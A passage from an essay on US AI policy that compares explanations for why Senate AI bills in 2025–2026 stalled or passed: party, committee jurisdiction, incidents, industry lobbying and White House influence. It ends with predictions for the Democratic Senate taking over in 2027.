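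### What explains the pattern better

Party doesn't explain much about how strong AI legislation is. Cruz and Hawley are both Republicans who chaired hearings in the same Senate, but their bills are at opposite ends of the scale from weak to strong. Most of the other proposals have sponsors from both parties. Democrats didn't pass a strong AI law either when they ran the Senate in 2023 and 2024.

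The committee that receives a bill explains more about its progress than the tone of the hearing does. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the testing bill and the GUARD Act a month apart. The GUARD Act would add a chapter to the federal criminal code, so it went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley, Blumenthal and Britt sit, and the committee approved it unanimously. The testing bill would create a program at the Energy Department, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. A year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote. The comparison isn't perfect, because protecting children is more popular than testing models, but it shows why a bill can stall after a hostile hearing. The committee that held the hearing may have no authority over the bill, as with the rival committees that Talbert and colleagues studied.

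Incidents explain the timing of proposals and sometimes their content. In May 2025 Cruz hoped to remove restraints on AI, and by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. Cantwell, who had joined in the praise at the friendly hearing that month in 2025, later wrote her own framework. Neither change followed a hostile hearing in their committee. But incidents haven't yet led to a law. Brian Schatz, a sponsor of Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return early from its recess if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, which suggests that senators didn't consider the incidents up to then comparable to a bank failure.

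Company lobbying best explains outcomes when the industry agrees. The industry accepted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed almost unanimously. It also largely wanted preemption, but couldn't get it even from a Republican Congress because governors, attorneys general and child safety advocates opposed it. Companies have split on frontier safety, with OpenAI backing the Commerce talks and Anthropic doubting them. A split between Philip Morris and its rivals helped a strong tobacco law pass, but in that case Philip Morris, the largest company, supported the bill.

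The White House has the best record of the five. The first lady supported the one law that passed, and the president signed it. Trump opposed new regulation throughout the September rush, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus in Congress. Johnson followed the president's lead in the House. But the administration's support isn't enough, since preemption failed despite it. With only one law and one president since January 2025, the administration's influence is also hard to separate from the Republican majority's.

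### The next Senate

Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, which will help distinguish between these explanations. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which has authority over the testing bill and any bill like Warner's, and Hawley will lose his own chairmanship.

If the committee matters most, a strong bill on frontier AI should get a markup in 2027, whether or not the hearings are hostile. If the White House matters most, that bill should still fail, since Trump could veto it. Cantwell's October framework also records what she wanted before she could choose the witnesses. A bill that closely matched it would suggest a selection effect, while a bill that changed after testimony in the direction the witnesses had asked for would be better evidence that the hearings mattered.
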